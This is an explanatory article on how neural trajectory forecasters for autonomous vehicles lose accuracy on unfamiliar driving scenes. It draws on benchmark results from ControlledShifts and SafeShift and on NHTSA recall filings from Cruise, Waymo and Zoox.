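# Out-of-distribution failure and adversarial distribution shift in trajectory forecasting for autonomous vehicles

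## What does a trajectory forecaster do, and when is a driving scene out of distribution?

Trajectory forecasting estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds, based on how they have just moved. An autonomous vehicle needs these estimates because present positions alone do not determine which path is safe. For example, a gap in oncoming traffic may close before the vehicle turns into it. Most current forecasters are neural networks that engineers train once on recorded driving and then install in vehicles. Those vehicles will meet streets, drivers and events absent from the recordings, and forecasts tend to get worse in such unfamiliar scenes. Whether a scene counts as unfamiliar depends on what the forecaster computes and what its training optimises.

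### Between perception and planning

The ego vehicle is the autonomous vehicle that makes the forecast and acts on it. Its software usually has three stages. Perception detects objects in camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and links the detections over time into tracks. The forecaster extends those tracks into the future, and the planner chooses the ego vehicle's path. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the main public datasets, identifies forecasts as the planner's primary inputs. Forecast errors therefore directly affect the choice of path. If the forecaster predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on but the cyclist turns left, the planner may choose a path through the place where the cyclist will be.

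At regular intervals, the forecaster receives the state of each road user, which consists of its position, velocity, heading and type (car, pedestrian, cyclist). It usually also receives a map that represents lane centres, lane boundaries and crosswalks as short line segments, and it sometimes receives the state of the traffic lights. Argoverse 2 provides ten states a second for each road user, and the forecaster observes five seconds (50 states) and predicts the next six (60 states).

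A trajectory forecaster typically outputs K possible future paths and a probability for each, with the probabilities summing to 1 (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026, *MoCAR*). Benchmarks mostly use K = 6. A single path is not enough because the same history can precede going straight, turning or yielding. Averaging a path that goes straight with one that turns left might produce a path over a traffic island, where no driver would go.

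### How an LSTM and a Transformer forecast the same scene

A car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and slows a little. A pedestrian stands near the crosswalk, and a left-turn lane opens ahead.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory vector from step to step. Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Prediction of Vehicle Trajectory via LSTM Encoder-Decoder Architecture*, built a forecaster for highway traffic from an LSTM encoder and an LSTM decoder. At each time step the encoder takes the other car's relative position and velocity, together with the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn, and updates its memory:

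$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_u u_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $u_t$ is the new input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ from $u_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. Entries of $f_t$ near 1 keep the old memory and entries near 0 erase it. After thirty steps, or three seconds, the memory vector summarises the car's approach to the junction, including its speed, its slight braking and perhaps a drift towards the left edge of the lane.

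The decoder starts from that summary. At each future step, it computes a probability for every cell of a grid laid over the road around the ego vehicle, with cells 5 m long and about 0.9 m wide. It then uses the selected cell as input for the next step. A wrong selection early on would carry into every later step, so Park and colleagues keep the ten most probable partial paths at each step, a procedure called beam search. For the car at the junction, some of the surviving paths would cross the junction and others would bend left.

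This design has no map, and it treats each surrounding vehicle separately. *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (2018) describes an encoder that takes the tracks of a vehicle and its six neighbours together, and a decoder that outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution over position at each future step. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) measured how much such context helps by adding information to an LSTM piece by piece. With motion history alone, the best of six predicted paths for a vehicle was off by an average of 2.63 m over eight seconds. Adding the map, the traffic signals and the interactions between road users reduced the error to 1.34 m. Assuming constant velocity, which yields only one path, gave an error of 11.0 m.

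A Transformer processes all parts of the scene at once instead of carrying a memory from step to step. Wayformer, for example, a model from the self-driving company Waymo (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022), first shifts and rotates the scene so that the car to be forecast sits at the origin. A small layer then converts each item in the scene (the car at one past moment, the pedestrian at one past moment, a piece of lane line, a traffic light) into a token, which is a vector of fixed length. Next, self-attention computes for each token a weight on every other token and updates it with the weighted mixture. The token for the car's latest state can therefore take in information about the crosswalk ahead and the pedestrian beside it in a single layer, however far apart their tokens are in the list.

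The decoder starts with k learned query vectors, roughly one for each candidate future. Each query gathers information from the scene tokens by the same kind of weighting. A final layer then turns each query into a probability and, for every future moment, a mean position with a spread in each direction. For their benchmark results, Nayakanti and colleagues produce 64 candidates and merge them into six.

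MoCAR, published in October 2026, is a current Transformer-based model. It cuts each track into short segments, compresses each segment into a vector, and predicts the next vector from the earlier ones, using attention over the map, the other road users and the other candidate futures. After each step, the network selects the lanes and vehicles near the endpoint of the new segment. For the car at the junction, a candidate future that has begun to turn left would therefore use the lanes of the side street. Like the LSTM decoder, MoCAR generates the future piece by piece, but it can use far more of the scene at each step.

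### What the training objective guarantees

LSTMs and Transformers differ in architecture and hardly at all in what their training optimises. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a scene as the observed tracks $X_j$, the tracks that followed $Y_j$, and the map $M_j$. With the map written as an explicit input, training searches for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

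$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(h_\theta(X_j, M_j),\, Y_j\big) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the forecaster, $N$ the number of recorded scenes, and $\ell$ a loss that grows with the gap between forecast and fact. The term $\lambda R(\theta)$ is a regularisation penalty, which commonly serves to hold the network back from fitting accidents of the recordings. The name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation. Nobody has to label the scenes by hand, since the recording itself contains the future that the network should have predicted.

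When a forecaster outputs K paths, a loss that pulled all of them towards the true path would make them nearly identical. Xu and colleagues, like Nayakanti and colleagues, therefore apply the distance part of the loss only to the path closest to the true one, and train the path probabilities with a separate term.

Suppose the recorded scenes and the scenes met in use are independent draws from one distribution, P. As N grows, the average loss over the recordings approaches the expected loss under P. A network that has not merely memorised its training scenes will then also have a low average error on new scenes from P. Engineers check this on held-out scenes. The Argoverse 2 team split its scenarios at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so a test score on that benchmark estimates the error under P.

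A forecaster's test error estimates its error only on scenes from the same distribution as the test set. If the vehicle's scenes come from another distribution, test error gives no bound on the forecaster's error there. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) observe in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* that the assumption of identical distributions rarely holds in practice.

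Even when scenes are drawn from P, a low average error does not guarantee a low error in any particular scene. Suppose that one training scene in a thousand contains a roundabout, and that the forecaster is 10 m off there and 1 m off everywhere else. Its average error is 1.009 m. Halving the error at roundabouts would reduce the average only to 1.004 m, so the training objective barely rewards that improvement. Real driving is also imbalanced. Ettinger and colleagues note that in the common case vehicles drive straight at constant velocity. A distance loss also does not account for the consequences of an error. A forecast that is one metre off towards an empty verge incurs the same loss as one that is one metre off towards the ego vehicle's path.

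### How researchers score a forecast

Most published results use four measures. For one road user, with true positions $y_t$ and K predicted paths $\hat{y}^k_t$ over T time steps, the two distance measures are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^k_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}^k_T - y_T\rVert.$$

MinADE (minimum average displacement error) is the average distance in metres between the true path and the best of the K predictions. MinFDE (minimum final displacement error) is the distance at the final time step only. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which no predicted path comes within a set distance of the true one.

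Suppose the car at the junction ends up at (30, 0), 30 m ahead and still in its lane, and the three predicted endpoints are (27, 0), (30, 4) and (20, 0). The final errors are 3, 4 and 10 m, and minFDE is the smallest of these, 3 m. With a threshold of 2 m, the scene counts as a miss.

These numbers also ignore the direction of the error. In the example, the endpoint (27, 0) puts the car in the correct lane but a little slow, while (30, 4) puts it in another lane, yet the two errors differ by only a metre. Ettinger and colleagues therefore set separate miss thresholds for sideways and lengthwise error, and scale them with speed and with time into the future.

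MinFDE also does not depend on the probabilities. If the forecaster had given (27, 0) a probability of 10% and (20, 0) one of 80%, minFDE would still be 3 m, but a planner that relied on the most probable path would have an error of 10 m. A variant, brier-minFDE, adds $(1-p)^2$, where p is the probability of the best path, which gives 3.81 in this example. Counting only the best of K paths can make a model look much more accurate than counting a single path. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on the Argoverse 2 test set, DONUT, a strong recent forecaster, has a final error of 1.16 m if the best of six paths counts and 4.06 m if only one path does.

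The collision rate is meant to reflect safety more closely. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within a set distance (0.25 m in its tests) of another road user's true path. The rate therefore measures how often predictions are implausible, not how often vehicles crash. Hagenus and colleagues instead count collisions between predicted paths, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

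A forecaster can also have a smaller distance error than another but a higher collision rate. On scenes that Navarro and colleagues split at random, with no deliberate shift, Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.3 m, against 10.6 m for a simple network that used no map or neighbour data. But Wayformer's collision rate between predicted and real cars was higher, at 6.0% against 4.8%.

### The recordings

Three public datasets recur in this literature. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has about 104,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in all, from six US cities, and its forecast horizon is eight seconds. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each, or 763 hours, also from six US cities. The older nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from two cities, or 5.5 hours of driving. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, also lists INTERACTION, which has about 16.5 hours of recordings,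 filmed mostly from drones at busy places such as roundabouts.

None of these datasets is a representative sample of everyday traffic, and the two largest are not meant to be. The Waymo and Argoverse teams searched far larger driving logs for merges, turns and close encounters and kept those. A benchmark forecaster's distribution P therefore depends as much on how the scenes were selected as on the cities where the vehicles drove.

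### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, and two kinds of shift

A scene is in-distribution if it comes from the same process as the training scenes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For a forecaster trained mainly on straight city streets, next week's traffic on those streets is in-distribution, while a traffic circle in a town the recording vehicles never visited is OOD.

Researchers use "OOD" more loosely than the definition. A few traffic circles among 250,000 training scenes strictly belong to P, but Guo and colleagues still call underrepresented intersections and circles OOD. This looser sense is defensible because a forecaster trained on five examples of something is hardly better prepared for it than one trained on none. However, two authors who both report "OOD error" may be describing scenes that differ from the training data to quite different degrees.

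A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of scenes in training and in use. If x is the forecaster's input (tracks and map) and y is the future trajectories, then P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of situations P(x) changes, but people in any given situation behave as before. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. If riders behave the same way in both cities, moving a forecaster from Detroit to Miami produces a covariate shift. *CAMNet* (2025) raises the same concern about road layout, since Argoverse 2 comes only from the United States, where roundabouts are less frequent than in European cities.

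In a conditional shift, P(y | x) changes, meaning that people behave differently in the same situation. For example, pedestrians may approach identical crossings in two cities at the same speed and with the same gap in traffic, but most stop in the training city and most step out in the new one. Because the inputs are the same, the forecaster returns the same forecast in both cities, and it is wrong in one of them. A covariate shift can in principle be detected from the inputs before any harm is done, whereas a purely conditional shift shows up only afterwards, in the forecast errors.

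Whether a change in driving conditions is a covariate shift or a conditional shift depends on the forecaster's inputs. Suppose drivers brake earlier in rain. For a forecaster that receives the weather as an input, a wet month is a covariate shift. Navarro and colleagues point out that trajectory datasets generally lack weather and time of day. For a forecaster trained on those datasets, the same wet month is a conditional shift, because the same tracks and maps are now followed by earlier braking.

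Moving a forecaster to another country changes several things at once. *COTTA* (2026) concerns the transfer of a forecaster from Argoverse 2 to a Korean dataset of 20,739 scenarios, which two vehicles recorded on predefined routes in Daejeon and Sejong. The datasets differ in country, roads and recording method. They also differ in time window, with two seconds of history and four of future in the Korean dataset, compared with five and six in Argoverse 2. A fall in accuracy between two such datasets therefore cannot be attributed to Korean driving habits alone.

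### Out of distribution with respect to what?

A scene can resemble a forecaster's training data in some features and differ from it in others. If the forecaster was trained in Austin and Pittsburgh, a car driving at a steady 50 km/h on a straight road in Daejeon has a familiar speed and road shape but is in a new city. A driver reversing down a Pittsburgh street is in a city the training data covers, but the maneuver is unusual.

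Navarro and colleagues turn this into a procedure with two parts. A characterisation function reduces each scene to the feature of interest, and a splitting function decides which values of that feature to withhold from training. They applied three such pairs to the same pool of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. One withheld the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, defined as road users that don't influence the ego vehicle. Another withheld the 15% with the highest safety-relevance scores. The third, for road layout, represented each map as a graph, grouped similar graphs, and withheld the groups most distinct from the rest. Because all the scenes come from one dataset in one format, this approach avoids the confusion of the Korean comparison, but it covers only shifts that exist within the Waymo data.

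The three withheld sets overlap little. Measured as shared scenes divided by all scenes in either set, the overlap between the road-layout set and each of the other two is 9%. Two random samples of 15% would overlap by about 8%, so knowing that a scene's layout is unusual gives almost no information about whether it is unusual in the other respects. The crowded and safety-relevant sets overlap by only 1%, well below chance. Most scenes that are OOD under one definition are therefore ordinary under another, and a claim that a forecaster "handles OOD scenes" is incomplete without the feature used to define OOD.

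Unfamiliar scenes are not always difficult, either. The road layouts in the withheld set were mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, while the complicated junctions stayed in the training set.

The shifts described so far, such as a move to a new city or a change in the weather, occur without anyone choosing them for their effect on the forecaster. In an adversarial shift, someone looks among the permitted changes for the one that makes the forecaster or the vehicle perform worst. An engineer may also run a search procedure to do this as a precaution. A forecaster may perform only modestly worse under many natural shifts and still fail under an adversarial one.

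## How much accuracy do forecasters lose on unfamiliar scenes?

In a controlled test published in August 2026, the final error (minFDE) of four Transformer forecasters rose by 8% to 37% on kinds of scene withheld from their training, depending on the model and the kind of scene. The loss also depends on the measure, because on dangerous scenes a forecaster's distance error can stay flat while its predicted paths hit other road users twice as often. Part of the loss may arise because some scenes are harder to predict, and that part would remain even if the forecaster had trained on them. Recall filings from driverless fleets describe a few cases in which a wrong forecast preceded a collision.

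### Three sets of withheld scenes

Navarro and colleagues' ControlledShifts benchmark tests how much accuracy forecasters lose on unfamiliar scenes. It withholds scenes from the Waymo pool in three ways, producing a crowded split (many background road users), a safety-relevant split and a road-layout split. For each split, they trained on 70% of the scenes and kept another 15%, similar to the training scenes, for validation. The loss is the rise in error from the validation scenes to the withheld ones. A random split with the same proportions is the control.

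The four Transformers are AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR (Motion Transformer). They range from 1.5 million to 27.2 million parameters. The team shrank MTR from its original 60 million because they lacked the computing power to run it at full size. A fifth, "naive" model with 0.6 million parameters receives only the ego vehicle's past track, without the map or neighbouring vehicles. The table gives the change in minFDE, scored on the best of six predicted paths.

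| Model | Random split | Crowded | Safety-relevant | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean of all five | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |

The naive model lowers these means. For the four Transformers alone, error rose by an average of 23% on the crowded split, 13% on the safety-relevant split and 17% on the road-layout split, or roughly 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 m on a final error of about 3 m. On the random split, no model's error changed by more than 1.3%, so chance differences in which scenes land in the test set cannot explain increases of 8% or more.

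Other measures rank the shifts differently. The mean collision rate rose by 26% on the safety-relevant split, from 4.9% to 6.0%, although that split had the smallest rise in minFDE. The collision rate fell by 22% on the crowded split and by 5% on the road-layout split. Judged by collision rate alone, the forecasts would seem safer under these two shifts, but the miss rate on the crowded split rose from 47% to 59%. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the withheld road layouts demand less understanding of interactions but still require the model to judge braking and acceleration.

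The 21% loss on the crowded split needs some caution because Navarro and colleagues describe the test in two different ways. The split relies on labels from an earlier benchmark, CausalAgents, whose annotators marked which road users influenced the ego vehicle. Navarro and colleagues write in their main text that they removed the background road users from the test scenes, which ideally should not change the forecast for the ego vehicle. But they write in an appendix that the test uses scenes dense with background road users. If they did remove them, the 21% measures the effect of artificially emptying a scene, and the loss on a crowded street could be larger or smaller.

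### Unfamiliar, or just harder?

The naive model provides a rough check on how difficult the scenes are. It has no information about the map or the neighbours, so an unfamiliar junction or crowd cannot directly affect its forecasts. If its error rises on the withheld scenes, the most likely reason is that the ego vehicle's motion is harder to extrapolate there.

On the withheld road layouts, the naive model's minFDE fell from 8.0 to 7.7 m, which is consistent with the long, straight corridors that make up much of this set. All four Transformers did worse on the same scenes, and AutoBot's error rose from 2.5 to 3.5 m. Because the motion was slightly easier to extrapolate, harder scenes cannot explain an increase that large, and the unfamiliar layouts are the better explanation.

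The inference is weaker for Wayformer and MTR, which lost about 8%. A map rules out many paths at a complicated junction, so a model that uses it can do much better there than one that doesn't. The map helps less on a straight corridor, where the main uncertainty is the car's speed. The Transformers' advantage might therefore shrink on corridors even if they had trained on plenty of them.

AutoBot's errors on the random split are also unusual. Its average error is 2.48 m, almost as large as its final error of 2.52 m, whereas Wayformer's are 0.88 m and 2.31 m. Forecast errors normally grow with time, so AutoBot's intermediate points must fit poorly even on familiar scenes. The results for all four Transformers agree in direction, which is better evidence than AutoBot's 37%.

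Difficulty explains more of the loss on the crowded split. The naive model's error rose by 12% there, about half the Transformers' average. This model does not take background road users as input, so neither their presence nor their removal can have affected it, and the ego vehicle's own motion must have been harder to predict. On the safety-relevant split, its error rose by only 3%, against 13% for the Transformers. Subtracting the naive model's percentage from the others would isolate the loss due to novelty only if a harder scene raised every model's error by the same proportion, and there is no particular reason to expect this.

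A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture twice, once with scenes like the withheld ones and once without, and compare the two versions on identical test scenes. Any difference beyond the normal variation between training runs would come from the missing training data. Navarro and colleagues train a version of each model on the random split, but they report its error only on that split's test scenes.

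### Two scores that rank the models in nearly opposite order

Navarro and colleagues condense their results into a quality score and a stability score. Both divide a reference error by the model's error, so a value above 1 means that the model does better than the reference. For each measure m, they take the geometric mean of this ratio on the validation scenes ("seen") and the withheld scenes ("unseen"), and then average over five measures (minFDE, brier-minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate):

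$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

Quality measures how much better a model performs than the naive model on the same split, and stability measures how well it keeps the accuracy it has on the random split.

On the road-layout split, for example, Wayformer's minFDE is 2.72 m on seen scenes and 2.93 m on unseen ones, compared with 8.04 m and 7.68 m for the naive model. Dividing the naive model's error by Wayformer's gives ratios of 2.96 and 2.62, with a geometric mean of 2.78. Wayformer scores only about 0.9 on collision rate because its predicted paths hit other road users slightly more often than the naive model's do. Averaging all five measures gives a quality score of 2.02. For stability, the minFDE ratios are 0.85 (2.31/2.72) and 0.79 (2.33/2.93),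 and the full stability score is 0.89.

Averaged over the three shifted splits, the scores are as follows.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The near reversal has two causes. First, Wayformer gets much of its accuracy from the map and the neighbours and can lose that accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, whereas the naive model uses neither. Second, stability is measured as a ratio, so the same absolute increase in error lowers it far more for an accurate model. An extra half metre is 5% of the naive model's 10.6 m error but 22% of Wayformer's 2.3 m.

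The naive model's first place in stability depends on one split, though. It scores 1.19 on the road-layout split but 0.95 on the crowded and safety-relevant splits, and it would have come third if it had scored 0.95 on all three. The road-layout split divides the same pool of scenes as the random split. If its seen part counts for 85% and its withheld part for 15%, the naive model's minFDE over the whole pool is 8.0 m, compared with about 10.6 m when the model is trained on a random sample of that pool. Withholding certain layouts from training should not make a model a quarter more accurate over the whole pool, so chance variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so the size of that variation is unknown.

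This problem affects the stability scores much more than the losses in the first table, because each of those losses comes from testing a single trained model on two sets of scenes.

Stability alone is a poor guide for choosing a forecaster. Wayformer's final error on the withheld layouts is still less than half the naive model's. AutoBot is the least stable model, but it has the lowest collision rate of the five on every split. On the safety-relevant scenes, its collision rate rose by 45%, the largest increase of any model, but only to 3.2%, compared with 6.6% for Wayformer.

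### More collisions at the same distance error

The safety-relevant split builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for safety relevance and held out the top 20%. Their score combines features of single road users, such as speed and acceleration, with features of pairs, such as time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash.

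A score computed only from the recorded tracks would miss dangers that a driver averted. If a driver brakes early for a pedestrian, for example, the two never come close and the recording looks harmless. Stoler and colleagues therefore also extend the driver's past motion along the lane at constant speed, as though the driver were distracted, and score that hypothetical path against the pedestrian's real one. They use the higher of the two scores.

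They tested MTR, which led the Waymo leaderboard at the time, and A-VRNN, a recurrent network like the LSTM. They measured collision rate as the average number of other road users that a predicted path would hit, given the paths those users actually took. MTR's rate rose from 0.044 on the validation scenes to 0.100 on the withheld ones, and A-VRNN's rose from 0.042 to 0.099. With a random split, each model's rate changed by no more than 2%.

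MTR's final error was 1.59 m on both sets, and A-VRNN's rose by about 5%, from 5.26 to 5.55 m. The doubling in collisions is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts became less accurate. Even the recorded tracks had a collision rate more than three times as high on the withheld scenes (0.017 against 0.005), presumably in large part because road users passed so close to each other that the measure counted contact. In such tight scenes, a forecast that is off by 1.59 m is more likely than elsewhere to place a road user where another vehicle is. After subtracting the recorded tracks' rate, MTR's collision rate still more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.083. A planner that relied on these forecasts would face more false conflicts and would probably miss more real ones, even though the usual accuracy figure did not change.

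Stoler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same study when they withheld clusters of scenes defined by lane shape and similar features, without regard to safety. On this comparison split, MTR's final error rose by 3% and its collision rate fell by 15%. Navarro and colleagues later also found a higher final error and a lower collision rate on their road-layout split.

MTR's 127% rise in SafeShift is not comparable to its 28% rise on Navarro and colleagues' later safety-relevant split. Navarro and colleagues score danger from the ego vehicle's perspective, withhold 15% of scenes instead of SafeShift's 20%, and count scenes with at least one collision. SafeShift counts individual collisions and averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

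Stoler and colleagues also tried to reduce the collisions. They gave road users with high safety scores more weight in the training loss, added the score from the imagined constant-speed path as an input, and trained the model to assign higher probability to the candidate path with the fewest collisions. Together, the changes cut the collision rate on the withheld scenes by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN. For MTR, the first two changes without the third raised the rate by 3%, and the third alone lowered it by 7%, so the full reduction depended on combining them.

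MTR's improvement came with a loss of accuracy. Its final error grew from 1.59 to 1.91 m on the withheld scenes, and it also grew on familiar scenes. A-VRNN became more accurate, with its final error falling from 5.55 to 4.94 m, perhaps because it had more room to improve. MTR still had a collision rate of 0.086, about twice its original rate on familiar scenes, so the remedy closed only a quarter of the gap.

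### New cities, weather and datasets

All of these splits rearrange scenes from the Waymo recordings. An earlier benchmark, the Shifts dataset from the technology company Yandex, changed the place and the weather. Yandex's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* describes a competition on that dataset in which the training scenes come from Moscow and have no precipitation. The shifted development scenes come from Skolkovo, Modiin and Tel Aviv, and the shifted evaluation scenes from Innopolis and Ann Arbor, with precipitation included. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds to predict, at five positions a second.

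This is closer to what a company faces when it expands to a new city. But place and weather change together, so the comparison cannot show whether a loss in accuracy comes from snow, local driving habits or the street plan.

The competition's main score does not isolate the loss either, because it also depends on how well a model's uncertainty matches its errors. The organisers rank a model's forecasts from most to least uncertain, replace them one after another with the true future, and measure the area under the resulting curve of average error, where smaller is better. Suppose three forecasts have errors of 9, 2 and 1, so the average starts at 4. If the model is most uncertain about the forecast with error 9 and least uncertain about the one with error 1, the average falls to 1, then 0.33, then 0, and the area is 1.1. If the order is reversed, the average falls to 3.67, then 3, then 0,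 and the area is 2.9, even though the forecasts are equally accurate. Yandex also computes the score over familiar and shifted scenes together, so a good score may reflect accurate forecasts in Moscow, well-judged uncertainty, or a small loss of accuracy elsewhere.

Transfer between whole datasets tests a larger change, but it mixes the same causes as the Korean comparison. Navarro and colleagues take their error measures from UniTraj, a unified framework for vehicle trajectory prediction that Feng and colleagues published in 2024. Shared measures and formats make transfer tests easier to compare, but they cannot remove the differences in how each team selected its scenes. A forecaster that moves from a dataset with many close encounters to one with more routine driving may even appear to improve.

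### Wrong predictions in recall filings

Benchmarks compare forecasts with recordings, and no vehicle acts on the forecasts, so the scores don't measure consequences on the road. The best public evidence of those consequences comes from recall reports that manufacturers file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In at least three of these reports, the manufacturer describes the defect as a wrong prediction of another road user's motion.

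On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system detected both halves of the bus as it pulled out of a stop ahead, but the rear then hid the front. When the bus slowed down, the system inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

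In December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it extended into the next lane. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024), describes the defect as a possible incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and lists 444 affected vehicles. Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Vehicles in a fleet that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, as these two did, so one strange scene can cause several collisions before anyone updates the software.

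Zoox's collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 happened in a much more ordinary scene. A car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the car stopped to yield, but the robotaxi had predicted that it would continue, so it slowed down and steered to the right. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, Zoox described an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could lead to a collision at speeds above 40 mph.

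The forecaster may have included a path in which the car stops but given it a very low probability, an error that minFDE ignores.

The role of prediction in a later Cruise recall is less clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise lists a wrong prediction of the approaching road user's path as one possible cause, along with reduced sensor precision at close range and a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead.

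These filings confirm that prediction errors have contributed to collisions, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes because none of them identifies the type of model or states whether the training data lacked such scenes. The towed pickup is the most plausible case of an out-of-distribution failure, since Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare. The other cases involved more familiar scenes, since cars often creep out of driveways and articulated buses are common in San Francisco. Cruise also traced its defect with the bus to a software release from January 2023, so a faulty rule may have been the cause.

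The filings also don't give a failure rate. They report how many vehicles were running the affected software (300, 444 and 270) and describe four collisions across the three recalls. Comparing these figures with the benchmark losses would require knowing how often the fleets met similar scenes and predicted them correctly.

### Construction zones and floods

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show the reverse problem. The scenes were unusual, but the stated causes lie elsewhere in the driving system.

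In April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the system had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Failing to recognise a zone is a perception error, and setting the wrong priorities is most naturally a planning error. A forecasting error could also have contributed, for instance if the system swerved away from a vehicle it wrongly expected to cut in. Waymo's account doesn't mention one, and its remedy for the 3,871 vehicles was better recognition of construction zones, different priorities and lower speeds.

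The flooded-road recall has even less to do with forecasting. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the vehicle had detected the water and continued at reduced speed. The system responded wrongly to a hazard it had already detected, and no other road user's motion affected the decision, so a perfect trajectory forecaster would have made no difference. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles could drive in such conditions.

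Waymo's trouble with closed lanes continued after the construction-zone update. The company began resuming freeway service on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, police were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and a Waymo vehicle tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Forecasting could matter in such a scene because the police cars were deliberately driving unusually, but the incident alone does not show whether the system mispredicted their motion or predicted it correctly and tried to overtake anyway. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide.

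Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. This resembles the Cruise collision, in which the front of the bus disappeared from view. But Waymo described the remedy only as a better response to manual commands, so it is unclear whether the system mispredicted anyone's motion.

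## Why do LSTM and Transformer forecasters fail on unfamiliar scenes?

Most of the known causes come from training on recorded scenes, so they affect LSTMs, Transformers and other networks alike. Training on the average loss gives rare scenes little weight, forecasters learn cues that merely correlate with the future, and flexible architectures leave much to be learned from the data. Experiments support all three explanations. Forecasters may also stay confident on new scenes, and the ego vehicle's driving changes the traffic around it, but the evidence for these two causes is more argument than measurement.

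### Rare scenes and absent scenes

Training minimises the average loss, so a rare type of scene has little influence on the network's parameters. With a plain distance loss, a 10 m error changes the parameters no more than a 1 m error does, so large errors on a rare type don't increase its influence. A large network may still fit the rare scenes, but with only five roundabouts to learn from, it may just memorise them.

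Scene types missing from the recordings contribute nothing to the training loss, so networks with the same loss can give very different forecasts on those scenes. If every recorded road is straight, for example, "follow the lane" and "keep the current heading" fit the data equally well. But after a car has driven 15 m around a roundabout of 15 m radius, the constant-heading forecast is wrong by 7.3 m. Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, initial parameters and regularisation.

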